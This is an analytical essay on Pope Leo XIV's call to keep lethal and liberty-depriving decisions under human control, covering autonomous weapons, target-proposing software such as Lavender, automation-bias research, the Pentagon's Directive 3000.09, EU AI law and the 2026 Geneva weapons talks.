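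The political quarrel had started earlier, when Leo said that God is never on the side of those who once wielded the sword and now drop bombs. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson both answered by invoking just war theory. America (2026), a Jesuit magazine, complained that they mentioned the theory without attending to its principles. Neither man was defending autonomous weapons, but their replies illustrate Leo's worry that governments find the theory useful mainly when they want permission for war.

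Leo's defenders disagree about how much he changed the Church's teaching on just war. *In AI encyclical, Pope Leo moves church’s needle on slavery, just war* reports that Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for human development, told reporters that "one cannot talk about just war", though a right to self-defence remains. The philosopher Gregory Reichberg, writing for the Norwegian Catholic site katolsk.no (2026), thinks readers must first ask what Leo means by "war". If he means a policy that a state chooses for its own ends, condemning it leaves room for armed defence. Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?* denies that Leo has repudiated the theory, and notes that he uses its criteria to assess AI weapons.

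That last point is the most convincing reply to Word on Fire. The encyclical keeps most of the content of just war theory, including last resort (paragraph 197) and the protection of civilians (199). Leo does change the theory by recognising only one just cause, defence against attack, and reading it narrowly. Still, he could have avoided much of the confusion by saying that governments have abused the theory instead of calling it "outdated", a word that readers of an authoritative text will understandably take literally.

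### Does the ban need paragraph 192?

A Catholic who rejects paragraph 192 can consistently accept the ban on machine decisions, because the paragraph is about which wars a state may fight and the ban is about what anyone may do while fighting. Leo's argument in paragraph 198, that a decision to kill calls for conscience, applies to wars of both defence and conquest. It depends on some killing in war being permissible, since otherwise there would be no decision to reserve for a person.

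The argument about lower thresholds depends on the older theory, because someone who rejects the principle of last resort has no reason to mind that war has become easier to start. But Leo keeps that principle, and so do the critics who want to restore the whole theory. Many of them should therefore find paragraph 197 more persuasive than Leo makes it sound.

In 192, Leo still allows one kind of state to fight, a country resisting an invasion, and this exception is the part that causes the most difficulty for the ban. Such a country is often outnumbered, with its radio links jammed and missiles falling on its cities, so it also has the best claim to weapons that act faster than a person can. Leo's rules allow it to shoot down the missiles but not to let a machine choose which of the invading soldiers to kill, even if the machine would choose more carefully than the exhausted people defending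 the town.

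## When has a decision been handed to a machine?

The people defending that town would first have to know what counts as letting a machine decide. Most modern weapons divide the work between a person and software, and Leo XIV does not say when in an attack the decision happens.

An attack has roughly six steps: finding an object, identifying it, selecting it as the target over anything else nearby, approving the attack, carrying out the strike and, if circumstances change in time, aborting it. Armed forces call this sequence the kill chain and divide it in slightly different ways. The table shows who or what takes each step with a drone that homes in on a target its pilot chose, with software that proposes targets for an officer to approve, and with a weapon that searches an area by itself.

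| Step | Homing drone | Target-proposing software | Search weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Pilot, through the camera | Software | Weapon |
| Identify | Pilot | Software; the officer may check | Weapon |
| Select | Pilot | Software proposes, officer confirms | Weapon, within limits the commander set |
| Approve | Pilot or her superior | Officer | Commander, before launch |
| Strike | Software steers the last stretch | A crew, or another weapon | Weapon |
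| Abort | Pilot, until the radio link fails | Officer or crew | Commander, if there is a link |

In every column a person approves an attack, but what they know about the target differs. The pilot approves an attack on a vehicle she can see. The officer approves an attack on a name or a set of coordinates supplied by software, and the commander approves an attack on whatever matches a description. Asking whether a human approved the attack is therefore not enough. Francis's rule against machines choosing and Leo's call for effective, informed and responsible control together suggest a stricter test. Before the weapon strikes, someone must know which particular person or object it will hit, have enough information and time to judge whether that is right, and be able to refuse.

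### A drone that homes in on its pilot's target

The homing software that both sides use in Ukraine lets a drone finish its attack despite jamming. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such software could raise the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. With gains that large, neither side is likely to give up the software.

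The same approach worked in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones could continue towards them after losing the signal, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the American law and policy site Just Security.

Leo's demand clearly allows this. The pilot finds, identifies and selects the target, so a person decides whether to kill. She cannot call the drone back in its final seconds, just as a gunner cannot call back a shell after firing it.

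The answer changes if the drone may pick a substitute target. Suppose the marked tank drives behind a barn and a tractor comes out. If the software locks onto the tractor, nobody chose to attack the farmer. To comply with Leo's demand, an army would have to program its drones to crash harmlessly when they lose the marked target. The Spiderweb drones could also identify and prioritise targets with their own cameras. Only its settings keep a homing drone with that ability from becoming a search weapon.

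American policy makes the boundary harder to find. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only what an operator has selected, but the operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for single tanks across the area, they are acting as search weapons, though the army could still call them semi-autonomous. Leo's demand would require the operator to look again and select the targets before the drones attack.

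### A weapon released to search an area

Leo clearly rules out a weapon that an army releases to find and kill people by itself, with no link to an operator. A commander authorises the mission, but nobody identifies or selects the victims, or can stop the attack once the weapon has found them. Leo gave a further reason in his first consideration, where he told the researchers that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences people cannot adequately foresee or control. He was speaking of AI in general, but his description fits a weapon whose commander learns only afterwards whom it attacked.

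Leo's position is less clear when the commander sets narrow limits. For example, one commander might watch live video of three tanks in an empty valley and send a weapon to search two square kilometres for tanks for ten minutes. Another might send the same weapon, running the same software, to search 400 square kilometres for a day. The first commander knows almost exactly what the weapon will hit, while the second knows only what type of target it will look for. On a strict reading of Francis's rule, even the first commander has let a machine choose which of the three crews to kill. Leo's sentence about control, taken alone, would probably permit her attack.

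Weapons that target equipment are also uncertain cases. One that searches a desert for radars might satisfy both Francis's rule and Leo's demand for control if the commander had good reason to believe that nobody was near. A weapon that searches for tanks is much harder to defend, because when it selects a tank it also selects the people inside.

Some weapons choose their own targets while a person watches. The American company Anduril sells a drone called the Altius, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones under one operator. Just Security reports that Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", someone who supervises and can step in. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said the operator must still make the final decision on each target. The same drone can evidently work either way.

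The two settings differ most when the operator does nothing, perhaps because she is busy with another drone or has misread her screen. A drone that needs her approval will then hold its fire, while one that she can only veto will attack, so only the approval setting protects the person on the ground from her inattention. Leo's demand allows that setting if she has time to look. Whether it allows the veto setting depends partly on the difference between the Italian "controllo" and the English "oversight", and the address does not settle the question.

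### Have search weapons already chosen human targets?

The decision to kill has probably already been handed to a machine, but the public evidence is thin. Ukrainian intelligence reported that in February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, a drone that circles until it finds a target, then crashes into it. It can work without a radio link and, reportedly, find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. Ukraine has examined captured Russian drones closely throughout the war, but it has an interest in portraying Russian weapons as lawless. Even if the V2U can select its own targets, soldiers may still have chosen the ones it flew towards.

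A similar dispute surrounds an older case in Libya. In 2021 United Nations investigators reported that Libyan government forces had attacked convoys and retreating fighters with drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, that could operate without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted fully autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's precision strikes. The public still does not know whether people or the drones selected the targets.

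The difficulty is likely to persist, because investigators can learn from a wreck what the software was able to do, but seldom which setting it was in. Only the attacker's own records would show that, so Leo's demand for traceable decisions is important for enforcing any ban as well as for assigning blame.

### Software that proposes targets

The best-known case is Lavender, a system that listed suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 magazine that in the first weeks of the war in 2023, an officer typically spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, since a woman on the list had to be a mistake. One of them said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

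The Israeli military denied this account. It said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and the military's own orders. The two accounts are not entirely incompatible, because an army can have a written rule that exhausted officers ignore. But the officers spoke anonymously, and the military has not published records that would let anyone else determine what happened.

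If the officers told the truth, a human approved every strike, and the army never formally let a machine decide. This process still fell far short of Leo's standard, because someone who checks only a target's sex is not informed, and his control has almost no effect. Lavender also resembles the list of suspects in the Italian text of the October address, except that an army drew up Lavender's list and used it to decide whom to bomb.

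Suppose software proposes 120 strikes an hour to one officer, which leaves her 30 seconds for each. If one in ten is wrong, the error rate +972 reported for Lavender, she receives twelve wrongful proposals an hour. If her review catches a quarter of those, she rejects three and approves nine, and the records will show that a human authorised each wrongful strike.

The officer prevents three of the twelve wrongful strikes that would have happened without her. If she never rejects a correct proposal, she approves 117 proposals an hour and rejects only three, about one every 20 minutes, and people doing work that monotonous tend to stop paying attention. If she took five minutes over each proposal, she could review only 12 an hour, and the army would need ten officers to keep up. If the extra time let them catch three quarters of the mistakes, three wrongful strikes would get through instead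 of nine.

Leo's second criterion in paragraph 199 of the encyclical is that people have time for judgment. He does not say how much time, and no single minimum would suit both intercepting a missile and striking a man asleep in an apartment block. But the example suggests that an outsider could check whether an army takes the criterion seriously by asking how many proposals each officer reviews in an hour and how many she rejects. An army that cannot afford ten officers can also give the officers it has more time by slowing the software down.

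The United States now uses AI in its own military campaigns. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, from the Washington news site NOTUS, reports that the Pentagon has pushed to deploy AI-powered systems in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran. Just Security adds that in Iran, AI automated or advised on parts of the kill chain before and after anyone aimed a weapon. Neither report describes how long officers spent on each target or how often they rejected one, so the reports don't show whether these officers had more control than the Israeli officers described earlier.

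Some military analysts think the usual definition of an autonomous weapon has become too narrow for this kind of war. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. A ban using that definition could cover software like Lavender, which a ban using the usual definition would miss. CSIS, however, wants the armed forces to adopt such software properly, with new doctrine, training and closer work with industry.

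### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues put students in a simulated cockpit with a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice. When the advice was wrong, the students followed it about 65% of the time, even though they could see other gauges that they knew were always accurate.

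The best-known study on a military question, published by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn in 2024, is now mostly of historical interest. In their experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Participants also relied more on advice when the task was hard or when the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

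These were members of the public, and had much less contact with AI than people have today. The pattern is still a warning for armies, because a short course might turn a sceptical recruit into someone who knows just enough to trust the software too much.

In experiments also published in 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, studied a choice closer to the one Leo has in mind. More than 550 people took part in a simulated drone mission. The researchers first showed them images of civilians and of the damage a strike can do, so that they would take the choice seriously. The participants then saw a rapid series of aerial pictures with symbols that marked enemies or civilians. One picture came back without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at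 random.

Holbrook's participants recorded their own judgments before they saw the robot's. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in 58% of cases in one experiment and 67% in the other, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance. Requiring an officer to record her own judgment before she sees the machine's may therefore not be enough to prevent automation bias. However, the participants had only faint memories of the pictures, and an officer who can look at the target again should have more confidence in her own judgment.

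Expertise helps people resist a machine's wrong suggestions, but only partly. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

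Training in AI does not remove the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half of them saw language model advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. They scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors.

The medical results may not apply to war, and none of these studies measured soldiers making real decisions. An officer who distrusts software might also make the opposite error and ignore a correct warning that a building is a school. But people followed bad advice in all these settings, and the doctors had more time than the officer, who has 30 seconds. I assumed she would catch a quarter of the mistakes, which is lower than the roughly one third that Skitka's students caught, but they did not have to keep catching mistakes through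 a night shift.

Armies could measure this for themselves. Airports test security staff by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. An army could similarly insert known mistakes into an officer's queue, with a safeguard to stop those strikes. If she approved most of them, her control would not be effective, regardless of her orders.

### Comparing the standards

The British group Article 36 introduced the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It caught on partly because nobody had defined it. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft in the Netherlands, tried to define it. They derived two conditions by adapting a theory of free will in which people control an action if they respond to reasons and the action is truly their own.

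They called one condition tracking, which requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the people in charge, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would not want to hit a tank whose crew is surrendering, a weapon that cannot recognise surrender fails this condition, even if a soldier presses the button. The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

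This is a better account of control than counting the people in the loop. The officer who approves a target every 30 seconds is in the loop, but her knowledge and conscience have little influence on what happens. The account differs from Leo's position on the search weapon, however. If engineers built one that reliably held fire whenever a good commander would, and the commander understood it well, both conditions could be met even if nobody judged the particular attack. Leo asks for that judgment in paragraph 198. His second requirement in paragraph 200, that the decision to use lethal force remain under human control, also concerns who decides, so a machine that responded perfectly to human reasons would not satisfy it.

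The Pentagon uses a third formula. Under its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Department of Defense's summary of the revision, a weapon must also have performed reliably under realistic conditions and its users must obey the law of war, among other requirements. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

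Horowitz explained in War on the Rocks, an American defence site, that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. He would rather drop the term "loop", because it suggests constant supervision, which soldiers do not exercise even over ordinary weapons. In his view, the human judgment that matters happens when people authorise force, before they deploy the weapon. A commander who releases a search weapon after careful thought could therefore meet the American standard and still break Francis's rule.

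Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 text and had instead copied its phrase about human judgment. American diplomats had defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level of judgment depends on the situation. They have a point, since a ship's crew facing a missile needs a different rule from an officer studying a house. But a critic can hardly use a standard of "appropriate" judgment to assess a particular attack.

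America's allies use similar wording, which leaves each government to decide what human involvement is appropriate. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional writing, quotes British military policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The British defence ministry also speaks of meaningful human control, but achieves it through "context-appropriate human involvement".

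| Standard | Homing drone | Approval every 30 seconds | Search weapon aimed at people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo XIV, with Francis's rule | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed in principle, if it meets both conditions |
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed | Probably outside the directive | Allowed after senior review |

In practice, American forces may be more cautious than the directive requires. Just Security interprets current policy as not authorising them to deploy any fully autonomous weapon for attack, and says there are no known reports that they have done so. It adds that the Pentagon has never said so directly.

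### A directive under revision

The 2023 text may soon change. The Pentagon did not revise it in 2025, but on 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording about human judgment is the latest publicly available.

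In his memorandum, Trump calls on the armed forces to adopt AI faster, and argues that it can make operations more precise and so protect civilians. He also wants military AI to be controllable, which he defines as the ability to monitor a system "and take corrective action as needed". A system could meet that definition if a supervisor could stop it, even if the supervisor chose none of its targets. Commanders remain accountable under the memorandum, but a commander can be accountable for an attack without having decided whom to kill.

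Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the annual defence bill that would keep humans in authority over lethal force, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Congress had already passed a section of the 2026 defence act on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements, which AGORA's database of AI policies describes in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. Neither measure bans autonomous weapons, but a law is harder to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite in three months.

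Companies have tried to set limits too. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts how Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. According to Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, the government responded by cancelling Anthropic's federal contracts and calling it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The June memorandum now orders agencies, with limited waivers, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Pentagon wants its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. That can include weapons that choose whom to kill, since no American law or treaty specifically forbids autonomous weapons.

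## Why did he include decisions about freedom?

Leo XIV's two examples in October, the list of suspects and the border-control database, come from policing, not war. The Italian text and the Spanish text in InfoVaticana's *León XIV advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial* (2026) both refer to a list of suspects, while the English text says "target list".

An arrest, a night in a cell and a removal at the border are all uses of force by a state, though much milder than an air strike. Officials can also decide on them in a similar way to a strike, when software matches data about a person against a description and someone with power over that person acts on the match. Leo XIV had already mentioned autonomous weapons alongside algorithms that exclude people when he presented his encyclical in May, and he then spoke of "the silence of those who have no voice when decisions are made".

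His argument about freedom is hard to find from his October citations. He supported the sentence about life, freedom and force with three paragraphs on war. The argument about freedom is in paragraphs 102 to 104, and he cited only 104, in his first consideration, where he says that people must sometimes refuse a use of AI.

### Mercy, neutrality and appeal

In paragraph 102, Leo worries that institutions will let automated systems make decisions about employment, credit, public services and even a person's reputation. In the Vatican's English translation, he writes that these systems do not know compassion, mercy, forgiveness or "the hope that people are able to change", a phrase he takes from Francis. He doesn't mention police or borders there, so in October he extended the argument to cases where the person may lose their liberty.

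Mercy is more ordinary in an office than on a battlefield. A clerk accepts a form that is a day late, or a parole board believes a prisoner who says he has changed. Software that predicts behaviour compares the prisoner with similar people from the past. It can take account of the ten years since his last offence, and so of how much such people change on average, but it may have no data on what changed in him. Leo goes further in paragraph 128, writing that a person's future "is not calculable". A statistician could reply that a 20% risk of reoffending is not a claim to know anyone's future, and that judges also make predictions when they refuse bail. Leo's worry applies best to officials who treat the 20% as a judgment of the man himself.

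Paragraph 103 is about responsibility. If an algorithm selects who is worthy and nobody answers for the choice, exclusion looks neutral and becomes hard to object to. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which brought down the government in January 2021, shows what he means. The tax authority used software to score benefit applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Civil servants reviewed the high-risk applications, but the software gave them no reasons for the scores. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayment of often ruinous sums. The software was only one cause, since officials also read the law as requiring full repayment for small mistakes.

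Leo concludes in paragraph 104 that AI is not morally neutral, because every tool embodies choices about what to measure and what to ignore. He says a system that treats some lives as less worthy, or excludes people "without the possibility of appeal", is already wrong and no longer a tool that someone could simply use well. His claim about unequal treatment is convincing, because the Dutch model penalised foreigners however conscientiously anyone used it. His claim about appeal is less convincing, because the institution using a system usually decides whether people can appeal. Two banks could buy the same credit-scoring program, and only one might employ somebody to hear complaints. Design does matter when a program is so opaque that nobody can say why it refused an applicant, since she then has nothing specific to challenge.

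### A list of suspects in London

London's Metropolitan Police publishes unusually full figures on its use of live facial recognition. Officers park a van with cameras in a busy street and load a watchlist of people they are looking for, including suspects and people wanted by the courts. Software converts each passing face into numbers, compares them with the list and alerts an officer if the match is close enough. The officer then decides whether to stop the person.

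According to the force, the cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces in the year to September 2025 and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. Officers made 962 arrests after alerts, none of them after a false one. Eight of the ten people the system misidentified were Black. Ten cases are too few to prove bias, but the National Physical Laboratory found in 2023 that the software made more false matches for Black people when the police set a low match threshold.

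On these figures, more than 99 in 100 alerts correctly match a face to someone on the list. The figures don't measure whether the police had good reason to put that person on it, which is the question Leo's example raises.

An accurate match can even make a bad list more dangerous. *Watchlists for the world*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes how India has used a no-fly list to stop Kashmiri journalists from travelling. The American campaign group Papers, Please! (2026) reports that US border agents received an automatic email about a traveller's reservations in advance, although nothing "suspicious" had singled him out. The group describes this as targeting dissidents and gives no error rates. In both cases the system seems to have identified the intended people, so better matching would not have helped.

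People stopped in London after a false facial recognition match can complain to the police or go to court, but few will go to court over a half-hour stop. Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works to keep young people away from knife crime, challenged the force in the High Court with the director of Big Brother Watch, a privacy group. He said officers held him for more than 20 minutes near London Bridge in February 2024 after a false match, and asked for his fingerprints even though he had shown identification.

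### Why most flags can be false

London's cameras have an easier task than many border systems, which try to pick out unknown offenders from ordinary travellers. Suppose 1 traveller in 10,000 is an offender, and a test is 99% accurate both ways: it flags 99% of offenders and clears 99% of everyone else. A million travellers would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 offenders | 99 | 1 |
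| 999,900 other travellers | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The test flags 10,098 people, of whom 99, about 1 in 100, are offenders. Software that looks for fighters in a town full of civilians makes false flags for the same reason, but offenders are much rarer among these travellers than fighters are in the town, so a far larger share of the flags is false. For even half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 innocent traveller in 10,000. The London system did much better than that, with about 3 false alerts per million faces, but recognising a listed face is easier than guessing someone's intentions from a booking.

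European states have screened air passengers under a common directive since 2018. Airlines send booking details to a national police unit, whose software compares them with databases of wanted people and with patterns officials have set in advance. In roughly the first seven months in Germany, the software produced 94,098 matches, and officials confirmed 277 of them, about 1 in 340. One reason so few were confirmed is that bookings often lack a date of birth, so a traveller can match by sharing a wanted person's name. The Court of Justice noted in 2022 that human review had shown at least five in six of the people flagged across the EU in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches.

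These figures are old, and software has improved since, but they show the value of a real human check. If an officer examined all 10,098 flagged travellers in the example and was also right 99% of the time, with errors independent of the software's, she would keep about 98 offenders and 100 innocent people on the list. The share of correct flags would rise from 1 in 100 to about half, but it would stay at 1 in 100 if automation bias led her to accept every flag.

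Even her careful review leaves 100 innocent people under suspicion. A few minutes of questions would be a minor burden for most of them, but a week in detention would not. A government therefore can't justify a system by its accuracy alone. Statewatch quotes the developers of a police database in the Maldives, launched in 2019, as claiming it can "automatically" identify suspicious travellers. That claim is nearly worthless unless we also know how many innocent travellers the database flags and what the police do to them.

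### What European law already requires

The EU has rules on most of the decisions Leo mentions, but the most detailed ones do not apply yet.

| Rule | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulation, Article 22 | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions | 25 May 2018 |
| Police data directive, Article 11 | The same for police and criminal justice, unless a law allows it with safeguards | 6 May 2018 |
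| AI Act, prohibited practices | No predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone; limits on live facial recognition by police | 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Testing, records and human oversight for many uses in policing, borders, work, credit and public services | 2 December 2027 |

Article 22 is less strict than Leo's rule. It allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human being to intervene. The article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to leave a loophole, since an employer could have a clerk click "approve" on every rejection. The Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, by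 ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling brings the law closer to Leo's demand for effective and informed control, which a clerk who only clicks "approve" cannot provide.

The court went further in its 2022 ruling on air passengers, barring software that changes its own screening criteria without human review. It also required that people be able to understand how the criteria work so that they can decide whether to sue. In practice, a traveller may never learn that the software flagged him if an officer quietly clears him.

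The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the EU postponed them by 16 months for certain uses, including law enforcement, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. The bans already in force stayed in place, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes.

Victims may also have to wait for the Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it depends on the rules in section 1 that define a high-risk system, so people probably can't rely on it before December 2027.

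Even then, the Act will be weakest in the areas Leo picked out. It requires two people to confirm a facial match before anyone acts on it, but lets governments waive this requirement for police and border work where they consider it disproportionate. It also exempts military and national security systems. An intelligence service's list of suspects could therefore fall entirely outside the Act, even though someone may lose their freedom because they are on it.

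### Is a wrongful arrest like a wrongful killing?

Leo says "never" about decisions over both life and freedom, but the reasons for an absolute rule are weaker when someone can correct the mistake. A bank can reconsider a loan, and a court can free a prisoner and award compensation. But the court cannot give back the months he spent in a cell, and it cannot always restore the job he lost. Deporting a refugee to a country where the police torture him can be as irreversible as a missile strike. Leo's rule against delegating irreversible decisions, in paragraph 198, therefore suggests a better dividing line than whether a decision affects someone's freedom.

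Read literally, "never delegate" would rule out automatic passport gates, where a machine decides whether to let a traveller through. But Leo asks in his next sentences for effective control, which an officer at a desk supplies. If the machine refuses a traveller, she loses a few minutes and can go straight to the officer, who checks her passport and can overrule the machine.

Governments could also let software approve people but require a person to refuse or detain them. Most mistakes by the software alone would then favour the individual, although a wrong release can harm others. The United States did the opposite in 2017, when its immigration enforcement agency changed its detention software so that it no longer recommended release.

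Human officials can be arbitrary too, which weakens the case for insisting on human decisions. In 2007 three American law professors, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared asylum decisions by judges in the same courts. In Miami, one immigration judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The outcome seems to have depended heavily on which judge heard the case, even though each judge was a person with a conscience.

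Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether software could make better bail decisions than judges. They trained an algorithm on data about people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and compared its choices with the judges'. They estimated that it could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants without increasing the share who failed to return to court, while also reducing racial disparities. This was a simulation, and real judges do not always follow such advice. When Kentucky made judges consider risk scores, Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly and that the judges then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

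Software trained on biased decisions will often repeat the bias, as Leo warns in paragraph 102. But software is easier to examine than a judge. An auditor can submit the same file twice, altering only the nationality, and see whether the score changes. Delay is also an injustice, and someone detained for three months awaiting a careful human hearing may prefer a fast machine that is usually right.

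Leo can argue that a decision to kill wrongs the victim if nobody with a conscience made it. But when a prejudiced judge jails a defendant, the judge's conscience does the defendant little good. It would help him more to know the reasons and have a prompt appeal to someone with the time and authority to release him. Leo asks for much of this in paragraph 105 and in the fifth consideration of his address, where he calls for people to be able to challenge decisions and obtain remedies. For most decisions about freedom, requiring reasons and a prompt appeal is a better standard than banning delegation. That standard fails when the harm comes before the appeal, as when an airline puts a refugee on a plane the same night. The case for requiring a person to decide first is then nearly as strong as it is for killing.

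## What did states decide in Geneva, and what rules apply now?

People can appeal a decision only if some institution will hear them. In the last of his five considerations, Leo XIV said more generally that people already know many of the right principles for AI but lack the institutions to put them into practice. Silverman quotes him asking for "shared standards, independent oversight, and clear mechanisms of accountability". In paragraph 200 of his encyclical, he had already asked for a national and international framework to curb the arms race in military AI.

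The Conventional Weapons Convention is the closest thing states have to such an institution for autonomous weapons. Its members can make rules, but it has no inspectors, no court and a very small secretariat, to which they added one full-time post in November. A new protocol would therefore set the shared standards Leo asked for but provide little of the oversight or accountability. The members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and could not agree to negotiate a protocol.

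### What a ban could cover

Leo did not define the lethal autonomous weapons he wanted states to ban. Governments could ban every weapon that selects its own targets, only those that target people, or only those whose effects their users cannot predict. The choice makes a large difference:

| Weapon | Ban on all | Ban on targeting people | Ban on unpredictable weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's automatic anti-missile gun | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
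| Harpy, which hunts radars | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Search weapon that hunts tanks | Banned | Allowed | Depends on the area and time |
| Search weapon that hunts soldiers | Banned | Banned | Depends on the area and time |
| Weapon that learns new targets after launch | Banned | Banned if it may attack people | Banned |

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable, and to restrict the rest. Its advocacy paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) states that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons". Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that a weapon is unpredictable if its operator cannot foresee the outcome, either because of its design or something that happens during use. An ICRC expert objected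 to weapons that target people because they reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

For the remaining autonomous weapons, the ICRC would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. An army could probably still send a weapon to search a small, uninhabited valley for tanks for ten minutes, but not to search a whole region for a day. Leo's sentence about effective and informed control suggests a similar limit.

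Francis's rule is stricter than the ICRC's position. A weapon that selects one tank out of three also selects which crew will die, but the ICRC would allow this because the weapon targets a vehicle. Soldiers on foot would then have more protection than soldiers in tanks. This difference is hard to justify if the objection is to a machine choosing who dies. It makes sense if the main worry is that software will mistake civilians for fighters, because there are rarely civilians in tanks.

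A total ban is easier to state, but it is harder to defend because the drafters would need exceptions for ships' anti-missile guns and for weapons that attack only unmanned equipment. After a few more exceptions, the treaty would look much like the ICRC's proposal.

### What the experts agreed in September

Guterres and Spoljaric, the heads of the UN and the ICRC, first appealed together for a treaty in October 2023. At the time, they wanted states to finish negotiating it by 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). When they renewed the appeal in August 2026, negotiations had not started. They asked states to begin "now" and gave no new deadline.

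The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes Carolyne Mélanie Régimbal, of the UN's disarmament office, as telling reporters that "some decisions must forever remain with the human being". Diplomats in Geneva had therefore heard much the same argument, in secular terms, two months before Leo made it to the researchers.

The convention's expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report lists "elements" that a future agreement might contain, beginning with a description of the weapons. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

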